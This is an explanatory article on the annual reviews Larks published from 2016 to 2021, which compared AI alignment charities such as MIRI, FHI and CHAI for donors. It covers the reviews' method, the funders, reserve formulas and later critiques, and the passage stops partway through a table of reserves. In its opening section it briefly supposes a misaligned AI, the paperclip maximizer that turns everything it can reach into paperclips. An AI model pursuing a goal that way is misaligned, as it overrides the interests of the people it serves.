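# Organization-by-organization reviews of AI alignment research for donors

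## The reviews, the field they covered and the donors they served

Each December from 2016 to 2021, an author writing as Larks published a long review of the year's research on the safety of artificial intelligence. The reviews appeared on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites popular with the field's researchers and funders. Larks grouped the papers by the organization that produced them, compared each organization's output with its budget, and ended with a decision about where to give that year. The reviews were meant to help donors who thought advanced AI might be very dangerous and who had little guidance in choosing among a dozen or so charities.

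### What alignment research is

Carroll (2018), in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, found no single accepted definition of AI alignment. A popular short definition, from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, was that a system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. This distinguishes misalignment from incompetence, where a system tries to do what the person wants but fails. A misaligned system becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

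Developers train an AI system towards a stated objective as if that objective were correct in every situation the system will ever meet, but no one can write such an objective. Shah, in *What's been happening in AI alignment*, calls this the specification problem. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has reason to turn everything it can reach into paperclips, because the goal sets no limit. The main proposed remedy is value learning, in which the system infers what people want from evidence about them instead of being given a finished goal.

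Larks's reviews covered mathematical work on how an ideal agent should reason, experiments with learning systems, forecasts of when human-level AI might arrive, and papers on what governments could do about it. In 2019, Larks began tagging papers by topic and used 19 tags. The reviews gave little attention to some subjects that other people file under AI safety, such as self-driving cars, unemployment and algorithmic bias, because Larks thought they mattered little unless the work on them also helped with much more powerful systems.

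### Who did the work and who paid for it

Part of the case for charity here is economic. A company that builds a dangerous system bears only a fraction of the harm it causes, so it has too little reason to spend money on preventing that harm. The incentive is much stronger when the harm falls on the company's own product, which is why Larks expected carmakers to make self-driving cars safe without donations. Universities will pay for research that other academics value, but Larks doubted that many academics would take up the more abstract questions about future AI without prompting.

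Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* names two wealthy technology investors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, as key funders of the early field. The same chronology lists eight new organizations for the years from 2013 to 2022, as the subject moved into the mainstream. Seven organizations, three of them from that chronology, turn up in several editions of the reviews. The last group below is a latecomer, founded in the year of the final edition:

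- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 and which is based in Berkeley, works mainly on the mathematics of reasoning and decision-making.
- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, studied AI alongside other threats to human survival.
- The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell launched at the University of California, Berkeley in 2016, does machine learning research, much of it on inferring people's goals from their behaviour.
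- The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small group that Seth Baum and Tony Barrett started in 2011, analyses risks from nuclear war to AI.
- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at Cambridge, covers a similar spread of risks; its founders announced it in 2012 and it made its first hire in 2015.
- AI Impacts, which Katja Grace founded in 2014, investigates when advanced AI might arrive and how abruptly.
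- Ought, which Andreas Stuhlmüller founded in San Francisco, tested whether people could answer hard questions by breaking them into easy ones.
- The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano set up in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, does theoretical alignment research.

The organizations varied widely in size. In 2016 GCRI spent about $170,000, FHI about $1.4 million and MIRI about $1.75 million, while CHAI opened with pledges of more than $5 million. A gift of $10,000 would have covered about three weeks of GCRI's spending or two days of MIRI's. OpenAI, then a non-profit, had pledges of about $1 billion, and DeepMind belonged to Google. Both did safety research that Larks admired, but neither had much need for a private donor's money.

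Two funders mattered most to the donors who read the reviews. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, advised the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna on giving away their fortune, and was probably the field's largest source of charitable money. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which the Centre for Effective Altruism created in 2017, pooled gifts from many people and let its managers choose the recipients.

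The LTFF and Open Philanthropy were barely separate at first, because Nick Beckstead ran the LTFF while also working as an officer at Open Philanthropy. In 2017 Larks thought this made Beckstead the most important funder in the field. Larks thought highly of Beckstead but did not want the health of the field to depend on one person, and wrote the reviews partly to help more donors judge for themselves.

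Some charities also needed those donors' money because Open Philanthropy deliberately covered only part of their needs. In 2017, it said it planned to fund roughly half of MIRI's budget. Larks disliked this policy because, at best, charities had to spend money courting other donors and those donors had to spend time researching charities, and at worst, good projects went unfunded.

MIRI's 2019 fundraiser raised $601,120, including matching funds, from more than 250 donors, according to its *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020). The average was at most about $2,400 per donor, though a few large gifts may well account for much of the total. MIRI had hoped to raise $1 million, and it spent about $6 million that year, so the fundraiser covered around a tenth of its annual costs. That was enough to pay for several researchers, but well short of what the institute needed to stay open.

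### What was missing in 2016

Before the first review, the advice available to donors covered one charity at a time. In 2016, Open Philanthropy published an assessment of MIRI that contained many criticisms and ended in a grant of $500,000. Larks found its disclosures "painful to read" because they described social ties between the assessors and the people they assessed, including shared houses. For donors, the more serious fault was that Open Philanthropy had not compared MIRI with any other organization.

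Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at FHI, had also explained why he had decided to give to MIRI. But Larks pointed out that it would have been improper for him to donate to FHI, his own employer. His decision was therefore not evidence that MIRI was a better place to donate than FHI, which was the comparison that mattered to many readers.

A donor with $5,000 can learn from an assessment of a single charity that it does good work, but not whether the money would do more elsewhere. By 2016 there were enough plausible alternatives to make the choice difficult. One reader of the first edition, the *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, wrote that this was "exactly the problem I've been debating recently". Another pointed out that the review was also useful as an overview of MIRI's and FHI's papers for people who had no plans to donate.

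In both 2017 and 2018, Larks noted that nobody else seemed to have tried to compare the charities. Larks welcomed a 2018 survey of the technical literature by a team at the Australian National University, but it was for academics new to the subject and did not compare charities.

### Two models and where they stop working

Larks introduced the project by comparing it to what GiveWell does for global health charities and what a securities analyst does for investors. Both comparisons explain a good deal about the reviews, but they fail in the same respect.

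GiveWell looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. For a charity that hands out mosquito nets, trials give an estimate of how many deaths a given number of nets will prevent, and the charity's accounts show what it costs to deliver them. Dividing the cost by the number of deaths prevented gives a cost per life saved, which a donor can compare with the figure for a vaccination programme. The estimates are rough and involve plenty of judgement, but they are in a common unit.

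The corresponding figure for alignment research would be the reduction in the probability of catastrophe per dollar, which nobody can measure. The catastrophe happens once or never, so there is no death rate to track and no untreated group for comparison. Larks wrote in 2016 that the field had no equivalent of GiveWell's life-years or an investor's profits, and that a lot would depend on judgement.

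Larks read the papers instead, asking how much each one added to the understanding of some problem and whether someone with no interest in safety would have written it anyway. Larks then compared an organization's output for the whole year with its spending that year to get a rough sense of average cost-effectiveness, meaning what the organization had got for the money it had already spent. A donor needs to know the marginal cost-effectiveness, or what the next dollar will buy, which Larks treated as a further adjustment to make by judgement.

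A reader who accepted all of Larks's judgements about the papers of 2016 could still have chosen to support either MIRI or FHI. Larks listed five papers as the most valuable of the year. Two came from MIRI, a third came partly from MIRI, one was a joint effort by FHI and DeepMind, and the last came from none of the charities under review. Larks was more confident that FHI's work would prove useful, because it addressed the problem more directly. But MIRI's work was less likely to be done by anybody else, and would matter more if MIRI turned out to be right about how advanced AI would develop. There is no common scale for weighing these considerations. Larks knew this, and admitted in 2017 and again in 2018 to having "failed to reduce charity selection to a science".

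The second comparison came from Larks's own career in investment. A securities analyst reads what companies publish, estimates what they will earn, and advises investors on which shares to buy. Larks worked in much the same way, relying mainly on public documents, sending draft entries to many of the organizations for correction, and listing personal connections at the end. Some of the advice to charities resembled what a shareholder might ask of a company. Larks suggested that they publish a short statement every year with a plain table of income and spending, and that senior staff hold a meeting and take questions when they visit a city with many donors.

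Companies report profits every quarter, so a stock analyst who misjudges them finds out fairly soon. Larks had no comparable way of learning from mistakes, because a judgement that some theorem will help make AI safe may go untested for decades. Shareholders can also reasonably care about average performance, since they own a slice of the whole company, including everything it already does well, whereas a donor pays for whatever the charity does next, which may be much better or much worse than what it did last year.

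### The six editions

Larks started each review's year in December so that papers released too late for one edition would count in the next. Entry counts and lengths are for the first four editions. The lengths are approximate and exclude bibliographies.

| Edition | Published | Research covered | Organizations with their own entry | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | December 2016 | December 2015 – November 2016 | 11, plus a joint entry for three more | 6,500 |
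| 2017 | December 2017 | December 2016 – November 2017 | 6 | 5,000 |
| 2018 | December 2018 | December 2017 – November 2018 | 17, plus one withdrawn on request | 15,000 |
| 2019 | December 2019 | December 2018 – November 2019 | 18, plus three funders | 16,000 |
| 2020 | December 2020 | December 2019 – November 2020 | – | – |
| 2021 | December 2021 | December 2020 – November 2021 | – | – |

The dip in 2017 occurred because Larks's day job left less time that year. The jump in 2018 came from wider reading and from new entries for university groups, company laboratories and several young charities. By then the document was too long to read through, and Larks told readers to go straight to the organizations that interested them. The 2019 edition added entries for funders, including the LTFF and Open Philanthropy, for donors who would rather let someone else decide where their money went. Larks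 observed that these donors would still have to evaluate the funders instead of the organizations. The 2021 edition was the last.

### The reader Larks had in mind

Larks wrote the reviews for donors who had already decided to fund work on AI risk, and did not try to show that money spent on alignment did more good than money spent on malaria or preventing pandemics. FHI, CSER and GCRI all did substantial work on other dangers, which Larks covered briefly or not at all. Larks suggested that donors who cared about those dangers should give the three organizations more credit than the verdicts did.

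The reviews were also written for readers without inside access. Larks set out the standard most fully in 2021, writing that someone who had ignored the field all year should be able to read the review and its links, then decide about as well as anyone could without interviewing the researchers. This was a high bar for public documents because much of the field's discussion took place in private drafts that Larks had not seen. In the 2019 edition, Larks warned that anyone after "the inside scoop" should look elsewhere. Larks also saw an advantage in relying on public work, since private information tends to favor the people one happens to know, while readers can check published papers for themselves.

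Larks disclosed an early stint at MIRI and friendships at many of the charities under review. By 2021 Larks had so many conflicts of interest that readers were told to assume one might exist for any organization in the document. The reviews gave donors without such connections an argument based mostly on evidence they could look up.

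## Why the reviews judged organizations and not individuals or topics

Larks could have sorted each year's research by author, by subject or by the organization that paid for it, and chose the organization. In the 2016 edition, Larks defended this choice over following individual researchers. Larks defended it again in 2020 and 2021, on mostly different grounds, in a short passage headed "Organisations vs Individuals".

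### Accountability and hiring

Under what Larks called a "researcher-centric approach", a donor finds out which researchers do good work and gives to the organizations that employ them. In an extreme version, the donor gives to the researchers directly. A donor impressed by *Logical Induction*, a MIRI paper on assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, would give to its lead author, Scott Garrabrant, rather than MIRI.

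Larks preferred to judge organizations partly because it kept them accountable. For example, four years after CSER's founders announced it, its website carried no published research, and Larks urged it to publish so that donors could consider it. A year later the site listed some papers. The review may not have caused this, since CSER had already told Larks that several pieces were in peer review. Such pressure also works only on a charity that needs donations. In later editions Larks worried that large reserves would free an organization from having to convince donors.

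Larks's other argument was about hiring. If research output depends only on the skill of the researchers, it hardly matters which organization gets the donation, because broadly the same people will end up employed. But if organizations differ in whom they hire, the donor has to work out which of them hires well, and that requires judging organizations.

The 2016 edition's discussion of the Global Priorities Project, a small policy group in Oxford, fits the first half of this argument. The project shared offices with FHI and wrote its main papers of the year with FHI staff. Larks thought that if all the project's supporters switched to FHI, FHI might hire the project's researchers, with some disruption from reorganizing but little long-term effect on the research.

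In most other cases the money does affect who works on what. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year, which would have let it hire four to six more full-time researchers. Some of those people might otherwise have left the field or never entered it. The employer also influences what a researcher works on. If nobody else would do MIRI's mathematics, as Larks believed, the same mathematician would presumably write different papers at MIRI and at CHAI.

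The first half of the argument would also undercut the review's purpose, because if the choice of employer made no difference, a donor would have no reason to compare MIRI with FHI. The second half is stronger, but a donor has to form some view of the people each organization hired to judge which one hires well.

### Past results against promising people

By 2020 Larks was arguing against "a sort of Great Man theory of investment", in which the funder's main task is to find somebody very clever who "gets it". Larks saw a lot of merit in this approach but thought funders who followed it would give too much to their own friends and to skilled talkers. Larks put more weight on historical results, perhaps because of a background in institutional investment. In practice, too, somebody with a few thousand dollars to give can rarely fund a researcher directly.

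Most of this reasoning supports looking at past results, whoever produced them. Garrabrant's papers are as public as MIRI's, and a donor could judge him on them without meeting him. Friendship can also influence assessments of organizations, as Larks had complained when Open Philanthropy disclosed its staff's social ties to MIRI. The reason that does favor organizations is practical. They accept donations from strangers, and many disclose their spending, which let Larks compare their papers with their budgets.

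An organization's record is also a poor guide to its future if its people leave. Larks ran into this several times. Rohin Shah, whose newsletter on alignment research Larks could not "praise highly enough", left CHAI for DeepMind around the end of 2020. Larks called the move unfortunate for CHAI but probably fortunate for the world. In 2021 the Centre for the Governance of AI became independent of FHI. Larks had thought its work there quite good and presumed it would continue to be, in effect crediting the new organization with its researchers' earlier record. The problem is worse when a group leaves together, as happened at OpenAI in December 2020.

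As a concession to the case for judging individuals, Larks began asking organizations whether anyone significant had joined or left. The organizations were far more willing to mention arrivals than departures, and in 2021 FHI shared neither. An outside donor relying on an organization's track record therefore has trouble finding out when that record no longer reflects its current staff.

### New organizations and the startup analogy

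Judging groups by their past output puts new ones at a disadvantage, because all their value lies in the future. Larks admitted this in every edition and defended the approach, but the reasons changed.

In 2016 Larks pointed out that many of the newer organizations, most clearly CHAI, already had enough money to run for a few years. They could spend it, publish, and let donors decide afterwards. If several million dollars did not produce a record worth judging, a little more was unlikely to help. Larks allowed one exception for threshold effects, where $6 million might attract a critical mass of talented people but $5.9 million might not.

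This defence works only for groups that start with plenty of money. AI Safety Support, which JJ Hepburn and Linda Linsefors founded in 2020 to coach people entering the field, had about $440,000 at the end of 2021 and planned to spend $650,000 the next year, so it had enough for roughly eight months. A donor would also have learned little by waiting for its papers, because it was a coaching organization.

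From 2017 Larks relied on an analogy with startups instead. A new company raises its first money from people who know the founders and understand the business. As it grows, it builds sales, accounts and a reputation that strangers can check, and eventually it sells shares to the public. Larks thought charities should be funded in the same way, with people who have close knowledge funding a new research group first and less expert donors taking over more of the cost once there is published work to assess. On this view, small donors lose little by ignoring new groups, because better-informed donors will fund them.

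Larks partly saw a weakness in the analogy between early donors and early investors. The people who know a new alignment group well are very often its friends, and they decide whether to fund it when there is the least evidence to correct them. Larks added in 2020 that even these insiders should use historical results more, to overcome their biases. But a new organization's only results are what its founders did elsewhere. Larks relied on such work to assess CHAI in 2016, when every paper on its website seemed to predate it. Because Stuart Russell had worked on relevant problems before, Larks thought there was a good chance the centre would do good work. Early donors also lack the financial incentives of early investors, who make a great deal of money if they pick the right company and tend to lose money if they back friends out of loyalty.

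### The case for backing researchers

Funders tend to know the researchers they back. Larks treats this as a source of bias, while supporters of funding individuals see it as the main advantage. These supporters say that a donor who knows the recipient has far more information than an outsider, and that no middleman stands between the gift and the work. They admit the arrangement can be somewhat awkward, since the donor has to make it clear that nothing is owed in return and that the support will not last for life.

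Large funders have a different reason. In *Projects, People and Processes* (2017), Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, asked how a few decision-makers can find many grants that they understand well enough to feel good about. He thought most funders combined three ways of delegating, based on projects, people and processes. Relying on people means the funder doesn't have to understand every piece of research, which is attractive in a field where few outsiders can follow the mathematics.

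A few people may also produce most of the research that matters. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) expects a small number of successes to account for a disproportionate share of the good it does, and funds both organizations with proven records and individuals with speculative ideas. If research is that lopsided, an organization's average output may be a poor guide to the one or two people worth funding. Larks's list of the best papers of 2016 offers some support for this. Paul Christiano co-wrote one of the five and contributed ideas to another, but worked for none of the charities under review. A donor who only compared MIRI with FHI would have missed his work.

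The strongest argument on this side may be that track records depend on institutional support. In early discussion of the 2020 edition, Linsefors argued that nobody should conclude much from existing institutions producing most of the research, because good research is even harder without colleagues, a salary and the other support an organization provides. A promising person without these things will have little to show, so a method that rewards past output will keep passing that person over. Small donors usually got around this by giving to a fund. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) round, for instance, included $30,000 for Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's independent work on AI safety.

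### Whose work shows what the next dollar buys

A donor who has chosen an organization still has to decide whose work to look at. Open Philanthropy and Larks disagreed about this in 2016.

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for papers and results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy, and received five. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favored work by newer staff. A large grant would pay for more hires, so the work of recent ones seemed the best guide to what the money would buy. Another reason was that Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, might have collaborated on MIRI's older papers.

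Two technical advisers reviewed each of the first four papers, eight academics wrote outside reviews, and one programme officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The advisers judged the combined work to be about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. That judgement covered five items, chosen partly because their authors were new, so it is weaker evidence about the institute as a whole.

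Larks thought the focus on new staff was plausibly a mistake. Stock analysts worry about companies that "buy growth", adding small, fast-growing businesses that distract investors from trouble in the main one. A research institute could do something similar without meaning to. Suppose four researchers produce eight good results a year. The institute hires two more, who produce two each, while the original four slow down and produce five between them. The institute now pays two more salaries, but its output has risen only from eight results to nine. A funder who looks only at the new staff would see two productive people and conclude that further hiring is worthwhile. Larks suspected that something like this explained why several organizations in the effective altruism movement had grown faster than their output.

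Larks is right that the newest employee's output differs from the extra output an organization gets by employing them. But looking at the whole organization can overstate the value of a new hire if brilliant founders raise the average and the next hire is mediocre. The best check is to compare total output before and after the hiring, which a yearly review is well suited to do. MIRI's spending rose slightly in 2017, to about $1.9 million, and Larks thought that, on published papers alone, it was "something of a 'down year'". One quiet year after a very good one is weak evidence of decline, though, and MIRI had also posted a good deal of unfinished work on its research forum.

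The most important of the five items was an early version of *Logical Induction*, which outsiders could not yet examine because MIRI had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. The following year Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* (2017) announced a further $3.75 million over three years. According to Larks, this was largely because the work had impressed one reviewer. Larks had already listed *Logical Induction* among the best papers of 2016, and so gave MIRI no credit for it in 2017.

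### Sorting by topic

Larks never claimed that sorting by organization was best for everybody. From 2019 the reviews referred readers who wanted to do technical research to an overview by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, because it covered older work and "organises by topic, not organisation". Later editions added other overviews. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) listed the safety problems identified for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most of what human minds can do, and surveyed then-recent attempts to solve them. Another overview, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "external safety".

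Two papers covered in the 2021 edition show why a donor and a researcher might group the same work differently. Daniel Filan and colleagues at CHAI looked for groups of closely connected neurons inside neural networks. Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI worked out how an image-recognition network detects curves. Both teams were trying to find out what happens inside a trained network, so someone planning to work on that question should read the papers together. Grouping them by organization is more useful to a donor, because CHAI was a plausible place to send money and OpenAI was not.

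Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* is the fullest topic-based survey from the years of the reviews. It concentrates on articles that offer some conceptual insight, and its long version has about 8,300 words, roughly half the length of Larks's 2019 edition. The short version, which another forum user reposted as *AI Alignment 2018-2019 Review*, opens with the basic arguments that AI is dangerous, regardless of who made them. Shah later based a talk on the survey and hoped it would help listeners find the parts of the field they wanted to explore.

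Shah left out or barely touched several areas, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a network), mainly because he had not been following them. These gaps do little harm in a guide for students, who can see which subjects are missing and look elsewhere, but they would be a serious fault in a guide for donors because an organization that spent its year on interpretability would appear to have done nothing. Shah also excluded or only briefly linked to papers whose main contribution was a better score on some measure, although donors would want to account for the funding behind that work too.

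Another drawback of reviewing by topic is that nobody agrees on the list of topics. In *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, Neel Nanda sorted research by the reasons people have for doing it: to prevent a particular kind of disaster, to carry out a plan for building safe AI, to do something useful in many possible futures, to clear up confused concepts, or to bring in more researchers. Nanda, who had recently spent several months trying to enter the field, found this the easiest way to understand why one person proves theorems about decisions while another trains a language model to write summaries. He warned that much of the work fits several categories. Larks had similar trouble with the tags on each paper. By 2021 there were 21 tags, including both "NearTerm" and "ShortTerm", and Larks advised readers to search for more than one.

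Donors still need some view about topics. In 2018 Larks wrote that people who wanted to make present-day machine learning safer would probably prefer CHAI, while those who wanted to reason directly about superintelligent systems would probably prefer MIRI. Larks admitted not knowing how to weigh the two approaches against each other. This comparison used each organization to represent a line of research. That works reasonably well for MIRI, which had a distinctive programme, but badly for FHI, which worked on almost everything.

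### Flint on the depth of research

The most probing response to the method was *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review* by Alex Flint, who had helped check the 2016 edition. Flint admired Larks for drawing conclusions as well as summarizing papers, and thought it was exactly right to read the papers and form a sense of their quality instead of simply counting them.

Flint doubted whether anyone could judge the research reliably. Flint most wanted donors to fund "depth", meaning technical work that really improves our understanding of how to build beneficial AI. It is very hard to say which papers from 2012 or 2018 had depth, even with years of hindsight, and Larks was judging papers within months of their release. A donor who sorted the papers by author or topic would face the same difficulty.

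Flint also rejected the reviews' theory of progress. Larks thought that identifying interesting problems attracts people to the field, that solving them brings prestige and attracts more people, and that the cycle repeats. Flint called this "completely wrong", arguing that most people find it hard to ignore noise, so growth in a field, as in a company or a body of software, makes important work harder by default. Flint wanted the field to grow slowly and aim for depth. Linsefors replied with doubts that noise mattered so much, having heard from someone at MIRI who hardly read other people's research. Linsefors thought the pressure to publish constantly was the main thing keeping academics from deep work. If enough donors followed a yearly comparison of papers with budgets, it would add to that pressure.

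Flint was heartened that some of the most important research was too well funded to need donations. But Flint found it "a little distressing" that, twenty years after MIRI's founding, the field had neither solved the alignment problem nor found a way to turn large amounts of money into progress on it. Linsefors thought the field still had plenty of room to grow by helping people who were already trying to do the work, many of whom had no organization supporting them.

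## How an organization's entry was built, and what happened when it disclosed little

Most of Larks's entries began with a description of the organization, followed by a paragraph on each of its main papers, then its finances and a donation link. Work on an entry started with a search for everything the organization had published since the previous December.

### Collecting the papers

Larks kept to the December-to-November year quite strictly. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, published its first paper one day too late for that year's edition. Larks left it for a 2022 review that never appeared.

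A paper published in one year may result from money the organization spent one or two years earlier, and Larks could only hope that output was steady enough for this not to matter much. It did matter for CSER. Its executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, explained in a comment on the 2018 edition that CSER's first postdoctoral researcher had started in autumn 2015 and most of the others in mid-2016. They began finishing papers during 2017, and most of those then went to journals for peer review. He thought 2018 gave a better idea of CSER's normal output and expected 2019 to be higher still.

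Many organizations' websites, the obvious place to look for their papers, were out of date. In 2021 Larks called it "a constant shock" that organizations would do useful research and then not upload it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's comment also listed 14 publications by CSER researchers that he said the 2018 entry had not covered. Few were about AI (one was about waterbird conservation), so the omissions probably made little difference to a donor who cared only about AI.

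CHAI published far more than Larks could read. In 2021 Larks covered only the CHAI papers that looked most interesting, and pointed out that a small organization with a single report would have had all of its work covered. This selection hurt CHAI by understating how much it produced, but also helped it by leaving out its less relevant work.

By then Larks was spending more time gathering scattered information and less time analysing it. The 2021 edition ended with an advertisement for an assistant who would email organizations, search their websites and fill in a spreadsheet.

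The emails asked a few simple questions, mostly about money and staff. In 2021 Larks added a question about which other organization each one would most like to see funded. The quality of the answers varied widely. In 2018 CHAI shared detailed accounts, CSER shared what Larks called "some very rough numbers", and FHI did not reply to emails about donations. The contact address on the website of the Median Group, a new research group, did not work.

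### Judging a paper

Each paragraph on a paper described its main idea and then gave Larks's opinion of it. One 2018 paragraph, for example, covered a paper by Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Sören Mindermann about machines that learn what people want by watching what they do. Someone who eats a third slice of cake may want the cake or may be failing to resist it. If people can be irrational in unknown ways, any set of values is consistent with their behaviour, given the right mistakes. Larks thought this basic point was "quite trivial" but had not appreciated how serious a problem it was. The paper also showed that choosing the simplest explanation of the behaviour does not solve the problem, which Larks thought was more significant. Larks rated the paper excellent.

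Larks was more critical of a paper by FHI's founder, Nick Bostrom, which argued that some technologies might destroy civilization by default unless governments watched people much more closely. Larks found fewer new ideas in it than might be expected from Bostrom, and complained that it barely discussed the danger of global surveillance. Larks also doubted that governments needed encouragement to spy on people.

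Larks called seven papers in the 2018 edition "excellent". Two came from FHI, two from OpenAI, and one each from DeepMind, an Oxford philosophy institute and a team outside the organizations under review. Larks did not add these ratings up into a score. He also needed some rule for sharing credit when a paper had authors at several organizations.

Larks generally valued mathematical results above introductions to the field and essays on strategy. A new theorem can build on earlier ones, while a new introduction often just replaces the last. But the mathematical papers were also the hardest for Larks to judge. In 2016 Larks admitted not really following the mathematics of one MIRI paper, and in 2021 called it "somewhat of a paradox" that the less valuable, wordier papers were easier for a non-expert to evaluate. Larks did not generally check proofs, and trusted researchers to report their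 experiments honestly. Donors were therefore getting a well-read outsider's opinion, which is more useful for assessing arguments about strategy than for assessing proofs.

The other main consideration was replaceability, or how likely somebody else was to have done the work anyway. Larks never put numbers on this, but a made-up example shows how much it can matter. Suppose one paper is worth 10 units, but there is a 90% chance that a researcher with no interest in safety would soon have written it. Another is worth 4 units, and there is a 10% chance that someone else would have written it. On average, the first adds 1 unit and the second adds 3.6.

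MIRI did very well on this test. Larks expected companies building self-driving cars or game-playing assistants to run into some safety problems early, in fairly harmless forms, and to solve them for their own reasons. MIRI's mathematics mostly dealt with other problems. When MIRI announced in 2016 that it would do more machine learning research, Larks thought this might be a mistake, partly because ordinary machine learning researchers could do that work. Larks conceded that those researchers generally had not done it. This is a problem for the test, because a donor needs to know whether other people will do the work, and their ability to do it is only weak evidence that they will.

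Larks also gave less credit to safety research that would make AI more capable. Some of the 2017 literature made present-day systems safer without addressing the larger problem, and Larks thought this work would probably speed up the arrival of unsafe human-level AI. Larks declined to name those papers.

### Sending out the draft

Six organizations received the draft, or the relevant part of it, before publication in 2016, and at least 22 did in 2021. This let them correct mistakes and add points in their favor. In 2018, Ought asked Larks to mention that it had applied for another grant from Open Philanthropy but expected to need more money even if it got the grant. When Larks wrote in 2019 that MIRI's researchers had not properly understood some of the academic philosophy they criticized, MIRI suggested adding that a leading philosophy journal had just accepted one of its papers.

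The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which provides staff and services to university research groups, was among the organizations that received a draft in 2018. After publication, it asked Larks to remove its entry. Larks did so "reluctantly", as a professional courtesy, and withdrew any suggestion that the initiative might be a good place to donate.

### Why papers counted and forum posts mostly did not

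Larks's first reason for concentrating on papers was that outsiders can read them. Public interest in AI safety had grown a lot by 2017, but Larks could not tell which organizations deserved the credit, because several had been promoting the subject at once and some of the growth would have happened anyway.

Second, Larks thought that governments make technical policy in consultation with experts, so no useful regulation would come until leading AI researchers agreed that it was needed. Good technical work could persuade these researchers, but public campaigns might annoy them by making concern about AI look like ignorant opposition to genetically modified food. Larks concluded that policy outreach to the general public probably did more harm than good.

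A donor who thinks governments can act usefully before AI researchers reach a consensus has reason to give some organizations more credit than Larks did. In 2018, for example, a paper by a team of Cambridge students recommended that Parliament set up a body to represent future generations. CSER helped the students with the paper and then helped them establish an all-party group of parliamentarians on future generations. Larks thought the paper looked interesting and noted that the group now existed. Such a donor may value the group more than the paper.

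Larks was also wary of giving credit for workshops. In 2017 Larks argued that a good workshop ought to lead to papers, which could be counted when they came out. This makes sense for a meeting of established researchers, but some workshops exist to find new ones. In 2019 Larks praised the workshops MIRI helped run for computer scientists, which had led to hires at MIRI and elsewhere, but admitted having no first-hand experience of them.

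The hardest case was MIRI's 2017 output. When Larks asked for its main achievements of the year, MIRI pointed to work on its research forum, including three posts about agents that have to predict each other. If each agent's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, a model of the pair can become circular. The posts stated the problem of finding agents whose models of each other are stable, and solved it as a fixed-point problem, by looking for a state that mutual prediction leaves unchanged.

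Larks thought this work seemed interesting but considered it unfinished, and decided to wait until MIRI had turned it into papers. Larks was giving most organizations credit only for finished work. MIRI could fairly have replied that academic publishing is slow and that the organization existed partly to do what universities could not. Larks accepted this argument for peer review. But without a proper write-up, outsiders and people hoping to enter the field would find the work extremely hard to evaluate.

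The decision considerably changed how MIRI's year looked. Larks told readers that if they counted the posts, MIRI would look much more productive and its research might even be speeding up. Without the posts, 2017 was a quiet year, and three of the six MIRI papers in the entry were largely clearer explanations of earlier work. One of those three was based on *Logical Induction*, which Larks had greatly admired in 2016.

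Delaying the credit was a reasonable compromise as long as MIRI kept publishing, but less than a year later MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results secret.

Larks relaxed the rule in later editions. From 2018, Larks gave finished explanations on blogs their own paragraphs, and in 2021 three of the four MIRI items discussed were posts, two of them records of conversations. MIRI had made so little else public that a strict rule would have left almost nothing in its entry.

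### Reserves and runway

The financial part of an entry was meant to tell donors how urgently an organization needed money. Larks measured this by its runway, or how long its reserves would last. The 2018 formula was:

runway in years = (cash and grants) ÷ (next year's budget − committed annual funding)

By 2021 Larks had simplified it:

runway in years = (cash and grants) ÷ (next year's budget)

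The 2018 version can count the same grant twice. Suppose an organization has $1 million in the bank, plans to spend $2 million a year, and has a grant that pays $1 million a year for three years. Its savings and the first grant payment cover the first year. After that, the grant covers only half the budget, so the runway is one year. The formula gives this answer if "cash and grants" includes only the money in the bank, because $1 million / ($2 million − $1 million) = 1.

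But if the whole $3 million grant is also added to the reserves, the result is $4 million divided by $1 million, or four years. The grant then both increases the reserves and reduces the budget they have to cover. Larks did include promised grants in CHAI's reserves in 2018, when CHAI appeared to have about two years' worth. Larks did not publish the calculation, so readers can't tell whether the same grants were also subtracted from the budget. The formula also fails when committed funding covers the whole budget, because it then divides by zero.

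The 2021 version gives the same organization two years of runway, counting the grant only once but treating all of it as available immediately. Some organizations thought the idea of a runway hardly applied to them. The Global Priorities Institute, a research group at Oxford, could not hire a researcher until it had the money for the entire contract, usually four or five years. Large reserves at such a place may already be committed to paying existing staff.

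In 2018 Larks thought a year's reserves were plenty. A reader objected that a charity that raises money once a year would then come close to bankruptcy every year, and that 18 months' reserves would give it half a year to recover from a bad fundraiser. Larks replied that a charity with 12 months' money in December could raise nothing all year and still survive until the next December, when donors could rescue it. But Larks admitted that this was unfair to other December donors, who would be left to rescue it, and accepted that 18 months might be more reasonable. The 2021 edition used 18 months.

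The table applies the later formula to four organizations in the 2021 edition. The last column compares each one's reserves with what it would need to cover 18 months of planned spending.

| Organization | Cash and pledges | Planned spending in 2022 | Runway | Reserves compared with 18 months' spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | $11,000,000 | $1,750,000 | 6.3 years | $8,375,000 more |
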